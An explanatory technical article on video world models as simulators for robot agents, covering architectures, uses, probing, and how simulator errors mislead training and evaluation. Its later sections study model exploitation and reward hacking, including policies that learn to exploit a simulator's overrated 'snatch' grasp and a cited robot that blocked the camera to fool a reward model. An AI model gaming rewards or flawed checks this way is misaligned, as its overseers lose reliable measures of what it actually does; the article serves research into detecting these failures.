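# Inspecting Video World Models Used as Simulators for Agents

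## What video world models are and how agents use them

A video world model is a neural network, trained on video, that predicts what a camera will see next. Many of these networks also take an agent's actions as input, so their predictions depend on what the agent does. Developers of robots, self-driving cars and game-playing agents use them as simulators. When the agent acts, the network generates the frames that would follow, without any physical machine having to move. In a conventional simulator, programmers specify the shapes, masses and equations of motion. A video world model instead learns whatever physics it captures from regularities in its training video.

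World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds 3D world models, traces the term "world model" to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that minds reason by running small models of reality. The essay also describes the loop that gave the term its technical meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and reward. The agent takes an action that changes the state of the world, where "state" means a complete description of every object, position and velocity. The agent never sees the state, only an observation such as a camera image, which it uses to choose its next action. A video world model predicts these observations. Whether it also contains anything that corresponds to the state is an open question for each model.

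The term "world model" is still used loosely. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Google researchers compare the field to language models in 2021 and say that many companies are building very different things under the same name, which makes them almost impossible to compare directly.

### One grasp as a prediction problem

Suppose a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to pick up a mug from a table while a camera films the scene.

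The world model receives the last few camera frames and a list of actions: move forward three centimetres, move down two, close the gripper, move up ten. It predicts the frames that the camera would record if the arm carried out those actions. The frames might show the fingers closing around the mug and lifting it, or one finger clipping the rim and tipping the mug over. This sequence of predicted frames is called a rollout.

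The actions can also come from a policy, the rule (usually a network) an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. Many current robots run a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the mug" into motions. To run the policy in the world model, an engineer gives the policy a starting frame, passes the action it chooses to the world model, returns the predicted frame to the policy, and repeats. The policy gets the same kind of input as on the real robot, but every image after the first is a prediction.

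What counts as an "action" differs between models, and the choice matters. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of models for robots and vehicles, describes the motion of a robot's hand by the change in its pose between one moment and the next:

ΔT_t = T_{t−1}^{−1} T_t

Here T_t is the position and orientation of the hand at time t. Three numbers give the shift and six give the rotation (three would suffice, but the longer form is easier for a network to learn). One more number gives the gripper's current opening, not the change in it, so a single hand takes ten numbers per step. NVIDIA chose pose changes to avoid the details of particular motor controllers. The input therefore describes how the hand moved, which may differ from what the motors were told to do. For example, a hand pressed against the table moves less than commanded.

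### Diffusion transformers

Most video generators, including Cosmos 3, are diffusion transformers. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence of items, called tokens, and uses an operation called attention to pass information between them. Diffusion is the procedure the network uses to turn random noise into a video.

The model first compresses the video, because raw video is too large to handle. It does this with an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that shrinks the video and a decoder that rebuilds it, trained together so that the rebuilt video resembles the original. Cosmos 3 uses the pretrained video autoencoder from another model, Wan2.2, and NVIDIA keeps it fixed while training the rest of the network. Each token covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels across four frames. At 640 by 480 pixels and 24 frames per second, one second of the mug scene holds about 7.4 million pixels,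 which are compressed to roughly 1,800 tokens. A fingertip may fill only one or two of those tokens.

During training, the computer takes a compressed clip x₀, draws random noise ε of the same size, picks a noise level τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two. In the common straight-line version of the method the mixture is

x_τ = (1 − τ) x₀ + τ ε

The network receives x_τ and τ and has to predict the direction from the clean clip to the noise, v = ε − x₀. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction over very many clips. From the predicted direction v̂ one can work out what the finished clip would be:

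x̂₀ = x_τ − τ v̂

This is the clean-sample estimate, and it is available at every step before the video is finished. When τ is close to 1, the input is almost all noise, so the best estimate is an average over all plausible continuations. If half of the similar training clips ended with the mug on the floor, the early estimate blends the two endings. The estimate sharpens as the noise level falls.

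To generate a video, the procedure starts from pure noise and takes small steps against the predicted direction until τ reaches 0. The decoder then turns the result into frames. Different starting noise can give a different video from the same frames and actions, so each rollout of the grasp is one sample from a range of predicted outcomes.

To tie the video to the robot, the model needs conditioning, meaning inputs that stay fixed and steer the result. In Cosmos 3, the conditioning depends on which tokens carry noise. To act as a simulator, the network receives the known frames and the robot's actions without noise, then predicts what the actions cause by removing noise from the future frames. NVIDIA calls this forward dynamics. With clean video and noisy actions, the same network infers which actions explain the footage (inverse dynamics). With noise in both, it produces actions and their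 expected visual result together and can serve as a policy.

Actions must also line up with the video in time, so that the gripper closes in the right frame. Cosmos 3 places all tokens on one physical clock. Video at 24 frames per second contains six four-frame blocks per second, and each block advances the clock by one unit. Each action from a log with 15 entries per second therefore advances it by 6/15, or 0.4 units.

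A video generator usually processes all the frames of a clip at once, with every frame able to influence every other. This works for film-making, but not for an agent that hasn't yet decided what it will do later in the clip. *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), from the video-generation company Runway, describes a solution. Runway first fine-tuned its audio-video generator on clips annotated with timed actions, then trained it further into an autoregressive model, which produces each chunk of video from the chunks before it. The model can accept new actions between chunks, and the session has no preset length. However, predicted frames become the input for later predictions, so errors can carry over. If a mug's handle disappears in one chunk, the next chunk starts from a mug without a handle.

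### Encoder-predictor models

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, belongs to a second family, whose models do not generate frames. Its core is a video encoder, a network that turns video into internal features, which are lists of numbers that summarise what is in each part of the clip.

Training starts by cutting a video into small blocks, each covering a patch of the image over two frames, and removing a large share of them. The encoder turns the remaining blocks into features. A second network, the predictor, uses these features and the positions of the missing blocks to predict the missing blocks' features. Its predictions are compared with the output of a copy of the encoder that processes the whole video. The copy's weights are a slowly moving average of the main encoder's weights, and the training signal does not flow through the copy. Both measures guard against a trivial solution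 in which the encoder outputs the same features for every video, making the predictor always right.

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video without robot actions. To adapt the model for robots, Meta then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. This predictor takes the features of the current frame, the pose of the arm and an action, and outputs the features of the next frame. For the grasp, the output is a block of numbers that should match what the encoder would produce from a real image of the raised mug.

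Much of a video is unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the grain of the table or the flicker of a lamp, and a model that predicts features can leave it out. The drawback is that the model produces no picture to look at, so researchers checking it have to work out what its features contain. In V-JEPA 2, they have looked for physical quantities such as speed and direction of motion.

Some models fit neither family. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, by Wang, Chou and colleagues, describes a model that builds a scene from coloured 3D points from five cameras, compresses it into a grid of small cubes, and predicts the next grid directly from the robot's actions, without diffusion. The model runs at more than 50 frames per second on one consumer graphics card, and because its prediction is three-dimensional, a viewer can render it from any side. However, it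 relies on a workspace that the researchers mark out by hand, and everything outside that workspace is either static or handled by separate models.

### Four uses

**Reinforcement learning inside the model.** The policy attempts the grasp in the world model thousands of times, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually has to come from elsewhere, because a world model predicts frames but doesn't rate them. When Google introduced Genie 3 as a training ground for agents (Jackson, 2025, *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*), it said the model has no information about the agent's goal and simulates only the results of the agent's actions. Developers therefore add a reward model, a network that takes in the frames, often with the instruction, and outputs a number for how well the agent is doing the task. The policy's score then depends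 on two learned networks. A policy may score well because the world model wrongly predicts the effects of its actions, which researchers call model exploitation.

The Dreamer line of agents is the best-known example of this training "by imagination". *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* presents the fourth version, which runs in real time on a single graphics processor. The researchers let a human player try a wide range of tasks inside its simulated version of the game Minecraft. They also trained the world model on robot recordings to see whether it could simulate object interactions in the physical world.

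**Synthetic training data.** Developers generate videos of successful grasps with different mugs, tables and lighting, and train the policy to imitate them. The policy never acts in the world model. Imitation requires actions as well as video. If a forward-dynamics model made the video, the actions are already known. If the video came from a text prompt, an inverse-dynamics model can infer them afterwards. Either way, the policy learns from any errors in the video. For example, if a mug rises although the fingers never touched it, the robot learns to close its gripper in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that the approach can work. They trained policies only on the output of their 3D model, then ran them on a real robot to fold cloth, insert a plug and push a T-shaped block. The public evidence is footage sped up twenty times, which shows that transfer is possible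 but gives little indication of how often it succeeds.

**Planning by comparing imagined futures.** A robot can also consult the world model while it works. Meta's robot version of V-JEPA 2 receives a photograph of the goal, say the mug in the air. A search procedure draws many candidate action sequences at random, and the predictor computes where each would lead. The procedure measures the distance between the predicted features ẑ and the features of the goal image z_goal,

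cost(a₁, …, a_H) = ‖ẑ_H(a₁, …, a_H) − z_goal‖₁

where H is the number of steps ahead and the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. It keeps the cheapest candidates, draws new ones close to them and repeats this several times. The robot carries out the first action of the winner, takes a new photograph and plans again. In Meta's tests each action took about 16 seconds of computation. No reward model is involved, but the distance to the goal image has the same function and can be wrong in its own way, for instance if the features barely change between a gripped mug and a mug just behind the fingers.

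**Ranking policies before deployment.** A laboratory with ten versions of a policy would need hundreds of physical trials to find the best. It can run the trials in the world model instead and count successes. Wang and colleagues do this by rendering the camera views that a policy expects and returning its actions to the model. They report that the predictions are detailed enough to tell a success from a failure, and show one example of each per task. Ranking is the least demanding of the four uses in one respect, because the simulated success rates don't have to be accurate. If two policies succeed in 70% and 50% of real attempts but 90% and 70% of simulated ones, the laboratory still picks the better policy. The choice can go wrong when the simulator overestimates one policy more than another.

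### The systems of late 2026

NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 is the most openly documented of the large systems. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, dates the release to 31 May 2026 and lists robotics, autonomous vehicles and "smart" factories as the intended uses. The two released sizes have 16 and 64 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). In *10M Downloads and Counting*, NVIDIA recommends the Cosmos models for predicting future states "for training and evaluation", for synthetic data, and as a base for robot policies. The technical report presents synthetic data as the near-term use and demonstrates a robot policy that ranked first on the RoboArena benchmark at the time, but it places complex training environments for agents "in the long term".

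Runway released GWM Worlds 2 on 3 September 2026. It generates 720p video with sound at 24 frames per second while a user steers. Runway lists robotics and the simulation of embodied agents among its uses, along with entertainment and design. Its controls are very different from those of Cosmos 3. Camera movements are numerical, and every other action is a text prompt with a start and an end time, addressed to a character or to the scene.

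Google DeepMind announced its newest world model, Genie 4, on 27 October as a real-time simulator with sound and improved physics (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, agents such as SIMA could learn new skills in the model's worlds. The page also shows an early robotics experiment in which a language model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a step-by-step plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the scene renders. The limits Google DeepMind lists include a maximum of around a minute of continuous interaction, and drift in visual details and in object permanence (keeping an object in the predicted world while it is out of sight).

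Text prompts can make a video world model less useful for testing a robot, because a prompt may specify the outcome being tested. "Pick up the mug" includes the mug being lifted, so a generator that follows the prompt faithfully will show a raised mug whether or not the grip would have held. The more closely the generator follows such prompts, the less its video reveals about the grasp. A prompt such as "Close the gripper by four centimetres" specifies only the motion and leaves the outcome open.

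World Labs doubts that video world models can train robots. It sorts world models by output into renderers, which produce images for human eyes, simulators, which produce a faithful state of the world, and planners, which produce actions. It classes Genie 3 and its own RTFM as renderers, whose output it says "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot." The company has an interest in this conclusion, since simulation is its business. In July 2026 it acquired the robotics firm SceniX, and *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds a real task as an interactive simulation and varies it thousands of times. World Labs reports that policies trained entirely in these simulations worked on physical robots, and that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on hardware. The system combines generated scenes with purpose-built robot simulation,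 so these results don't show that video generators alone would work.

The best evidence against World Labs' blanket verdict comes from SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in 3D virtual worlds. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent could act in unfamiliar photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, and improved there using only experience it had generated itself. An agent can therefore learn something in a renderer, but this improvement took place inside generated worlds, and the paper describes the step to physical robots as a hope for the future. Navigating a landscape also requires less precision from a simulator than grasping an object, where success depends on a few millimetres and the friction of a glaze. World Labs' verdict looks too strong for navigation but reasonable, for now, for grasping.

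### Terms for looking inside a model

Researchers can judge a simulator by watching its rollouts or by examining the network that produces them. The second method has a few terms of its own.

Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer while it processes an input. The smaller of the two released Cosmos 3 models has 36 layers, and each represents every token with 4,096 numbers. These numbers may encode how high or how heavy the mug is.

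A probe is a small model that researchers train to read such a quantity. They collect clips in which the height y of the mug is known, store the activations h from one layer, and fit a formula, usually a linear one:

ŷ = w · h + b

If the formula also gives the right height for clips that played no part in the fitting, the quantity is readable from that layer.

A probe can read a quantity from a layer's activations even if the network does not use that quantity to predict the video. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ equal to the mug's weight and h₂ equal to the opening of the gripper, and the next layer computes 3h₂ + 0·h₁. A probe will read the weight perfectly, but the predicted video would be the same whatever the mug weighed. Real layers have thousands of activations, and later layers respond to some combinations of them and ignore others. Information can remain in the activations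 because it was in the input or because it serves an unrelated purpose. The probe may also be reading something correlated with the quantity. If all the heavy mugs in the clips are dark, a probe that reads darkness will appear to read weight. A failed linear probe does not prove that the quantity is absent, since the network may store it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

Researchers test whether the network uses a quantity with an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations to see how the output changes. For example, they could shift h along the direction w that the probe found for height, run the remaining layers, and check whether the mug appears higher in the next frame. If the frame does not change, this prediction did not depend on the height information the probe found, at least not in that layer and along that direction.

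A shortcut is a cue or rule that predicts well on the training data without tracking the physical cause. The gripper number in the action input could supply one. A real gripper's fingers stop partway when they close on a mug and close completely when they miss it. If the recorded number is the measured opening, a half-closed gripper almost always means a held object in the training clips, so a network could predict a rising mug from that number alone, without representing contact. Its predictions on recorded data would be excellent. The flaw would appear when a policy or planner commands a half-closed gripper ten centimetres to the left of the mug and the model still predicts that the mug will rise.

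## Which simulator errors can mislead an agent

Every video world model makes errors, but most of these errors are harmless to an agent. For example, a robot's performance doesn't suffer if the grain of a table changes between two frames. An error matters when it changes which action the agent chooses or which of two policies a laboratory prefers. Such errors can be so rare that they barely affect a model's average accuracy.

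### A rare error that decides the outcome

Suppose a robot can pick up a mug in two ways. It can use a careful grasp, lowering its hand slowly and closing it around the mug, or a snatch, closing its hand around the mug while sweeping past.

| | Success in reality | Success in the world model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful grasp | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Snatch | 20% | 85% | 65 points |

Suppose snatches make up 2% of the recorded attempts engineers use to test the model. The average error is then 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 65 = 1.3 percentage points, which looks excellent. An optimiser that maximises success in the model still picks the snatch, because the model predicts 85% success for it and 60% for the alternative. On the real robot, success then falls by 40 points, from 60% to 20%.

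A second model might predict 70% and 30%, overrating both grasps by 10 points. Its average error is almost eight times as large as the first model's, but an agent that relies on it still picks the careful grasp, so the error doesn't hurt the agent's performance.

*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) examines whether models used for planning can support different decisions despite having equal total error. It proposes counting only errors in the quantities the decision depends on. This narrower measure predicted planning success better than total error did, and its advantage grew when the planner looked further ahead. Using it requires knowing which quantities matter and being able to read them off, which is easy when the state is a list of positions and speeds but hard when the prediction is a video.

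The usual training objective does little to remove such errors. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this objective weighs every part of the picture equally, so the small region where fingers meet object has little influence, although contact often decides the task. Liu and colleagues also used a separate reward model to score a world model's videos, and measured how often a successful action sequence scored better than a failed one. With their starting world model, this happened in about 71% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Further training on pixels kept lowering the pixel error slowly, but the ranking soon stopped improving.

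Decisive errors may also be concentrated in time. In *Events, Not Pixels* (2026), researchers tested world models of three computer games by replacing single predicted steps in a rollout with the true ones. Corrections at game events helped more than the same number of corrections at random moments. Visual details can still matter, as they did in earlier work the paper cites on a game model called DIAMOND.

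### Four routes from the flaw to the agent

Reinforcement learning makes the error more common as training goes on. If the policy snatches in a fraction p of its attempts, its success rate is (60 + 25p)% in the model and (60 − 40p)% in reality. At p = 0.02, these rates are 60.5% and 59.2%. Snatches earn more reward in the model, so training raises p, and when p reaches 1 the rates are 85% in the model and 20% in reality. The average error on the policy's attempts has grown from 1.3 to 65 percentage points, although the world model has not changed. Accuracy measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the simulator's accuracy on the finished policy's attempts.

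Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, warned that an agent can easily find a policy that looks good in the model but fails in the real environment, usually because it visits states far from the training data. *WoVR* (2026) describes the same danger for VLA policies. Errors build up over a long rollout until the video shows a false success, and training then pushes the policy towards it. Some training methods shorten rollouts for this reason. A flawed simulator can still be useful. On four real-robot tasks, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in their uncorrected world model raised the success rate by 8 percentage points on average, while training in the corrected one raised it by 20.

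A planner can find the error by search alone, since only one of its candidates has to be a snatch. If each candidate has a 2% chance of being a snatch, the chance of getting at least one is 18% with ten candidates and 99.8% with 300.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested planning with three published encoder-predictor models. Its main planner used the same kind of search as Meta's robot version of V-JEPA 2. It tried 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and kept the best 30 each time. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a conventional simulator. In a task where an agent had to pass through a door in a wall, the plan solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% when the search ran for 60. The predicted cost kept falling even as the extra search made the plans less successful.

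The problem is common but not universal. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The model's own predictions were almost no help in detecting these failures. In the wall task, predicted cost distinguished failing plans from working ones no better than chance, and for nearly all the failing plans, the predicted final scene was as close to the training data as a real frame. Plans could also fail without strange actions. In a task with a cube, the failure rate was still 16% when every action was kept within the range of the training data, because ordinary actions in an unusual order were enough to cause failures.

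A policy trained on synthetic data copies the simulator's errors instead of searching for them. A developer who generates attempts with 2% snatches and keeps those that look successful ends up with 2.8% snatches, so selection amplifies the flaw only slightly, and the harm depends mainly on how often the generator goes wrong. In *Grounded-Dreamer*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated robot videos, inferred the actions with an inverse-dynamics model, and replayed them in a physics simulator. In one case the video showed a successful grasp, but in the replay the gripper was in the wrong place and the task failed. The team then trained policies on different mixtures of confirmed and unconfirmed examples and ran them on a real arm in seven tasks. The better of two policies succeeded in 55% of attempts when the replay had confirmed all its training examples, 42% when it had confirmed four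 fifths, and 24% when it had confirmed half. If the total number of examples stayed the same, part of this drop comes from having fewer good examples.

Some errors can't be seen in the video because they are in the actions inferred from it. In *RoboCurate*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on real and generated data, and it succeeded in 22.7% of attempts at simulated tabletop tasks. Removing videos that a vision-language model judged physically implausible raised this to 22.8% with one published filter and 23.0% with another. A stricter procedure, which also checked whether the inferred actions reproduced the motion in the video, raised it to 29.3%. The researchers had found 27 samples with correct video but wrong actions, and one of the plausibility filters caught only 1 of them.

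Evaluation goes wrong when the simulator overrates some policies more than others. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares generated outcomes with those of a conventional simulator for 240 action sequences from four VLA policies. For the baseline world model, the best-fitting line was

apparent success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

On this line, a policy that always fails scores about 9%, while one that always succeeds gains less than a point. Weak policies gain most because the model shows failed grasps as completed. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in two other world models. The failures described in *BridgeV2W* (2026) suggest one physical reason: the model still predicted a successful grasp after small deviations that made the real grasp fail, so an imprecise policy fails less often in the model than in reality.

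Overrating weak policies shrinks the gaps between policies without necessarily changing their order. On the line, true rates of 10% and 50% become 18% and 55%. Scatter around the line causes reversals. The average error in the baseline is 13 points, so two policies a few points apart could easily change places. A simulator's good record on earlier policies is only limited evidence that it will rank new ones correctly. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank one that visits new states.

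### Exploitation and reward hacking defined

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define model exploitation as a reversed preference between two policies. They start from the standard mathematical description of a decision problem. A transition model T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R gives the reward for each state and action. The value of a policy π is its expected total reward,

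J_T(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Let T be reality and T′ the world model. The careful grasp and the snatch then form such a pair, since the careful grasp does better in reality (60% to 20%) and the snatch does better in the model (85% to 60%). The model that overrates both grasps by 10 points is not exploitable on these two policies, because the definition depends only on their order, not on the size of the error. A model may also have a reversed pair that no optimiser ever finds.

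Bhamidipaty and colleagues modelled their definition on the one for reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). In that earlier definition, the transition model stays fixed, and the two inequalities compare a true reward function with a substitute. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is one point per room. A substitute that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never reverses a true preference. A substitute that rewards only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

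Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that placed itself between the camera and the object it should have grasped. The images were accurate, but the reward model wrongly rewarded the robot. In the snatch example, where the robot is trained in a video world model, the score is fair but the video shows something that would not have happened.

### Why large policy sets always contain a reversal

In their central theorem, Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that any two transition models are exploitable on a set of policies that contains an open subset, unless the models rank all the policies in the set identically or at least one model gives them all the same value. A subset is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

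A variation on the invented example shows how a model can put individual grasps in the right order but still misrank a policy that mixes them. Suppose engineers have repaired the snatch, so that it succeeds 20% of the time in both reality and the model, and the careful grasp still succeeds 60% of the time in both. A third grasp, a scoop, succeeds 40% of the time in reality and 45% in the model. A policy that chooses at random, using the careful grasp 52% of the time and the snatch otherwise, succeeds in 40.8% of attempts in both reality and the model. This policy is therefore better than the scoop in reality but worse in the model.

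The general proof uses gradients. At any policy, the gradient of the value is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises the value fastest. If the real gradient and the model's gradient point in different directions, some change raises one value and lowers the other. A small step along that direction and a small step against it then give two policies that the real environment and the model rank in opposite order. To avoid this, the gradients must point the same way at every policy in the open subset. For a finite problem, the value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region fixes its behaviour everywhere. So if the gradients agree throughout the subset, the real environment and the model rank all policies identically.

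The theorem also holds if one considers only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that almost always take the same action in a given state, so it still applies when policies are well trained.

The theorem is less informative about the size of the loss from a reversal. In the example with the scoop, the loss from trusting the model is always under 5 points. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe theirs as binary and restrictive, and suggest a refinement based on *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. This gives a natural threshold for when behaviour is bad enough to count as hacking.

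### Exploitation as a special case, and finite sets

Any case of exploitation can be recast as reward hacking. Let π be the better policy in reality and π′ the one the world model prefers. Let F(π) list how often, with discounting, π takes each action in each state under the real transitions, and define a new reward function

R′ = F(π′) − F(π)

R′ rewards whatever π′ does more often than π. Under the real transitions, π′ therefore scores higher than π on R′ by the squared length of R′, which is greater than zero, while π still scores higher on the true reward. This makes the true reward and R′ a hackable pair. The construction starts from a reversed pair of policies, so it can't be used to find one.

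The reverse doesn't hold, because a substitute reward can be hackable on a set of policies even when no world model is exploitable on them. Suppose the true reward function rewards pressing a red button and the substitute rewards pressing a blue one, whatever the state. If one policy always presses red and another always presses blue, the substitute is hackable because it reverses their order. But the value of each policy depends only on the button it presses, so no error about the consequences can change the ranking, and no world model can be exploitable on these two policies.

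Reward functions and transition models also differ when the set of policies is finite, such as ten versions that a laboratory wants to compare. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set always allows a substitute reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, is not constant, and never reverses a preference. (Bhamidipaty and colleagues added a minor condition that the proof uses but the original statement of the theorem omitted.) No such general guarantee exists for transition models. In a counterexample with two states, two actions and three policies, one policy earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing, and the third always falls in between, whatever the transitions are. Every transition model therefore gives the same ranking. This rules out a model that ranks the policies differently without reversing a preference, but it also means that no model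 can mislead about the ranking. A finite set may thus be safe, but someone has to check, which for ten policies means comparing 45 pairs.

### How far ahead a model can be trusted

Since small reversals are nearly unavoidable, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank a pair of policies in opposite orders and the gap in value between the policies is more than ε under each model. The researchers then ask how long a task can be before ε-exploitability becomes possible.

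The answer rests on the simulation lemma, a classic result that limits how much the value of one policy can differ between two transition models. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the models' predictions for any state and action. This distance is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved the tightest possible version. When the reward function is the same in both, it reads

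|J_T(π) − J_T′(π)| ≤ B, where B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

The proof tracks how much probability the two models still share, which is at least 1 − δ after one step and at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. The shared part earns the same reward in both models. In the worst case, the rest earns 1 per step in one model and 0 in the other, so the gap is at most the sum of γᵗ(1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ) over all steps, which equals B. The older version of the lemma gives h(h − 1)δ because it subtracts the same amount of shared probability at every step, even when little remains. For h = 100 and δ = 0.05, the older version allows a gap of 495, although no policy can earn more than 100, while the tight version gives 83.

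The safe horizon follows in a few lines. If two policies make the models ε-exploitable, then

J_T(π) − J_T(π′) > ε and J_T′(π′) − J_T′(π) > ε

Adding the inequalities and regrouping the terms by policy gives

[J_T(π) − J_T′(π)] + [J_T′(π′) − J_T(π′)] > 2ε

Each bracket compares one policy across the two models, so neither can exceed B. Hence B > ε, and if B ≤ ε no such pair exists. Setting B = ε and solving for h gives the longest horizon for which the guarantee holds:

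H = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

If δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the reward of one perfect step, then H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps, which is under three quarters of a second for a robot that takes 15 actions per second. A four-second grasp takes 60 steps, so the same tolerance would require δ to be below about 0.0003. If ε is instead a tenth of the maximum total reward, δ can be as high as about 0.002, which is still very demanding.

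The loss can exceed the tolerance. An optimiser may choose a policy for an advantage in the model that is much smaller than ε. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the model can lose up to 2B in reality, which is 2 out of a possible 11 in the 11-step case.

Exceeding the safe horizon doesn't mean that exploitation will occur. Bhamidipaty and colleagues constructed two exploitable pairs of models with three states and an effective horizon of 10. The largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem could rule out only reversals above 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. No formula that uses only ε and δ can give a tighter limit, because some pairs of models reach this one exactly, including a pair in which the effects of two actions are swapped.

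### What the theory leaves open for video

The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove a similar result for the set of all policies that may also change with time. Neither result covers a robot with a camera, because its states are continuous, it sees only part of them, and its policy may use several past frames. One can rewrite a partly observed problem as a fully observed one whose states are the agent's beliefs, but these beliefs form a continuous space, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

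The theorem may also not apply to a policy network. A set of policies contains an open subset only if the action probabilities in each state can vary independently. A network shares its weights across all images, so changing its behaviour in one scene usually changes it in others, and the set of policies it can represent may contain no open subset. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues found that some infinite policy sets without an open subset avoid reversals and others do not.

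δ causes the most trouble in practice. It is a maximum over all states and actions, so it includes the error on the snatch, where the predicted outcomes differ from the real ones by 0.65, although the average error is 0.013. But no test set covers every situation a robot might face. Total variation distance also treats all differences alike. If a world model predicted every frame perfectly except for a one-pixel shift, its frames would never match the real ones. With the frames as states, δ would be 1, the worst possible value, and the safe horizon would shrink to 1 + ε steps, even if the shift made no difference to any grasp.

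## Testing generated rollouts against known outcomes

The most direct way to find an error such as the overrated snatch is to have the world model predict an event whose outcome is already recorded. This test doesn't require access to the network's activations, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can run but whose internals they can't inspect.

### How to run the tests

Engineers start with recordings not used in training, which include camera frames, the actions sent to the robot, and the outcome. They give the world model the first frames and the full list of actions, let it generate the rest, and compare the result with the recording. If the task involves a mug, for example, they check whether the robot's fingers touched it and where it ended up. They generate several rollouts per recording because each is one sample of the model's possible outputs.

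The actions should be the commands sent to the robot. If the log records the gripper's measured opening instead, a half-closed reading can reveal the outcome.

If most of the recordings show successes, a model can score well without predicting any failures. Suppose 90 of 100 recorded grasps succeeded. A model that shows a raised mug whatever the robot does will get 90 outcomes right. Engineers should therefore count separately how many real failures the model shows as successes, which here is all ten. A rollout that shows a completed task when the same actions would fail in reality is called a hallucinated success. To measure how often this happens, engineers need dozens of recorded failures, including unusual ones, such as fingers that close beside the mug or a hand that arrives too fast. They also need separate tests for objects that pass out of sight.

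The next step is to change one thing at a time. For example, an engineer can move the hand two centimetres to the left while keeping the starting frame, the other actions and the starting noise the same. In many diffusion world models, the starting noise is the only source of randomness (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026, *STRESSDREAM*), so any difference between the two rollouts must come from the changed action. If the real outcome changes but the video doesn't, the model has failed to account for the changed action.

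Finally, engineers run whole policies in the world model and compare predicted success rates with real ones. This test is harder to pass than a replay because the policy reacts to the predicted frames, so a small early error can change every later action.

Ordinary rollouts can miss rare failures. If a model shows a spill in 5% of its rollouts of some action, ten rollouts will contain no spill about 60% of the time. Seo and colleagues searched for such cases by adjusting the starting noise until a vision-language model recognised a failure described in words. They kept the noise statistically ordinary so that the video stayed plausible. They detected 94% of serious outcomes, such as task failures, up from 54%. The method can only find failures that the world model can generate.

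### What image-similarity scores miss

Many researchers summarise a replay with a score for how closely the generated frames resemble the real ones. The simplest is the mean squared difference between pixels. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares features that a trained network extracts from image patches, and lower values mean the images are more similar.

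Like the usual training objective, these scores average over the whole picture, so a small region that decides the outcome has little effect on them. Suppose a mug covers 1.5% of the frame and differs from its background by 100 brightness levels out of 255. If the model leaves the mug on the table when it should be in the air, 3% of the pixels are wrong, counting both places, and the mean squared error is 0.03 × 100² = 300. Making the whole frame 17 levels too bright gives almost the same error, 17² = 289, but only the misplaced mug turns a success into a failure.

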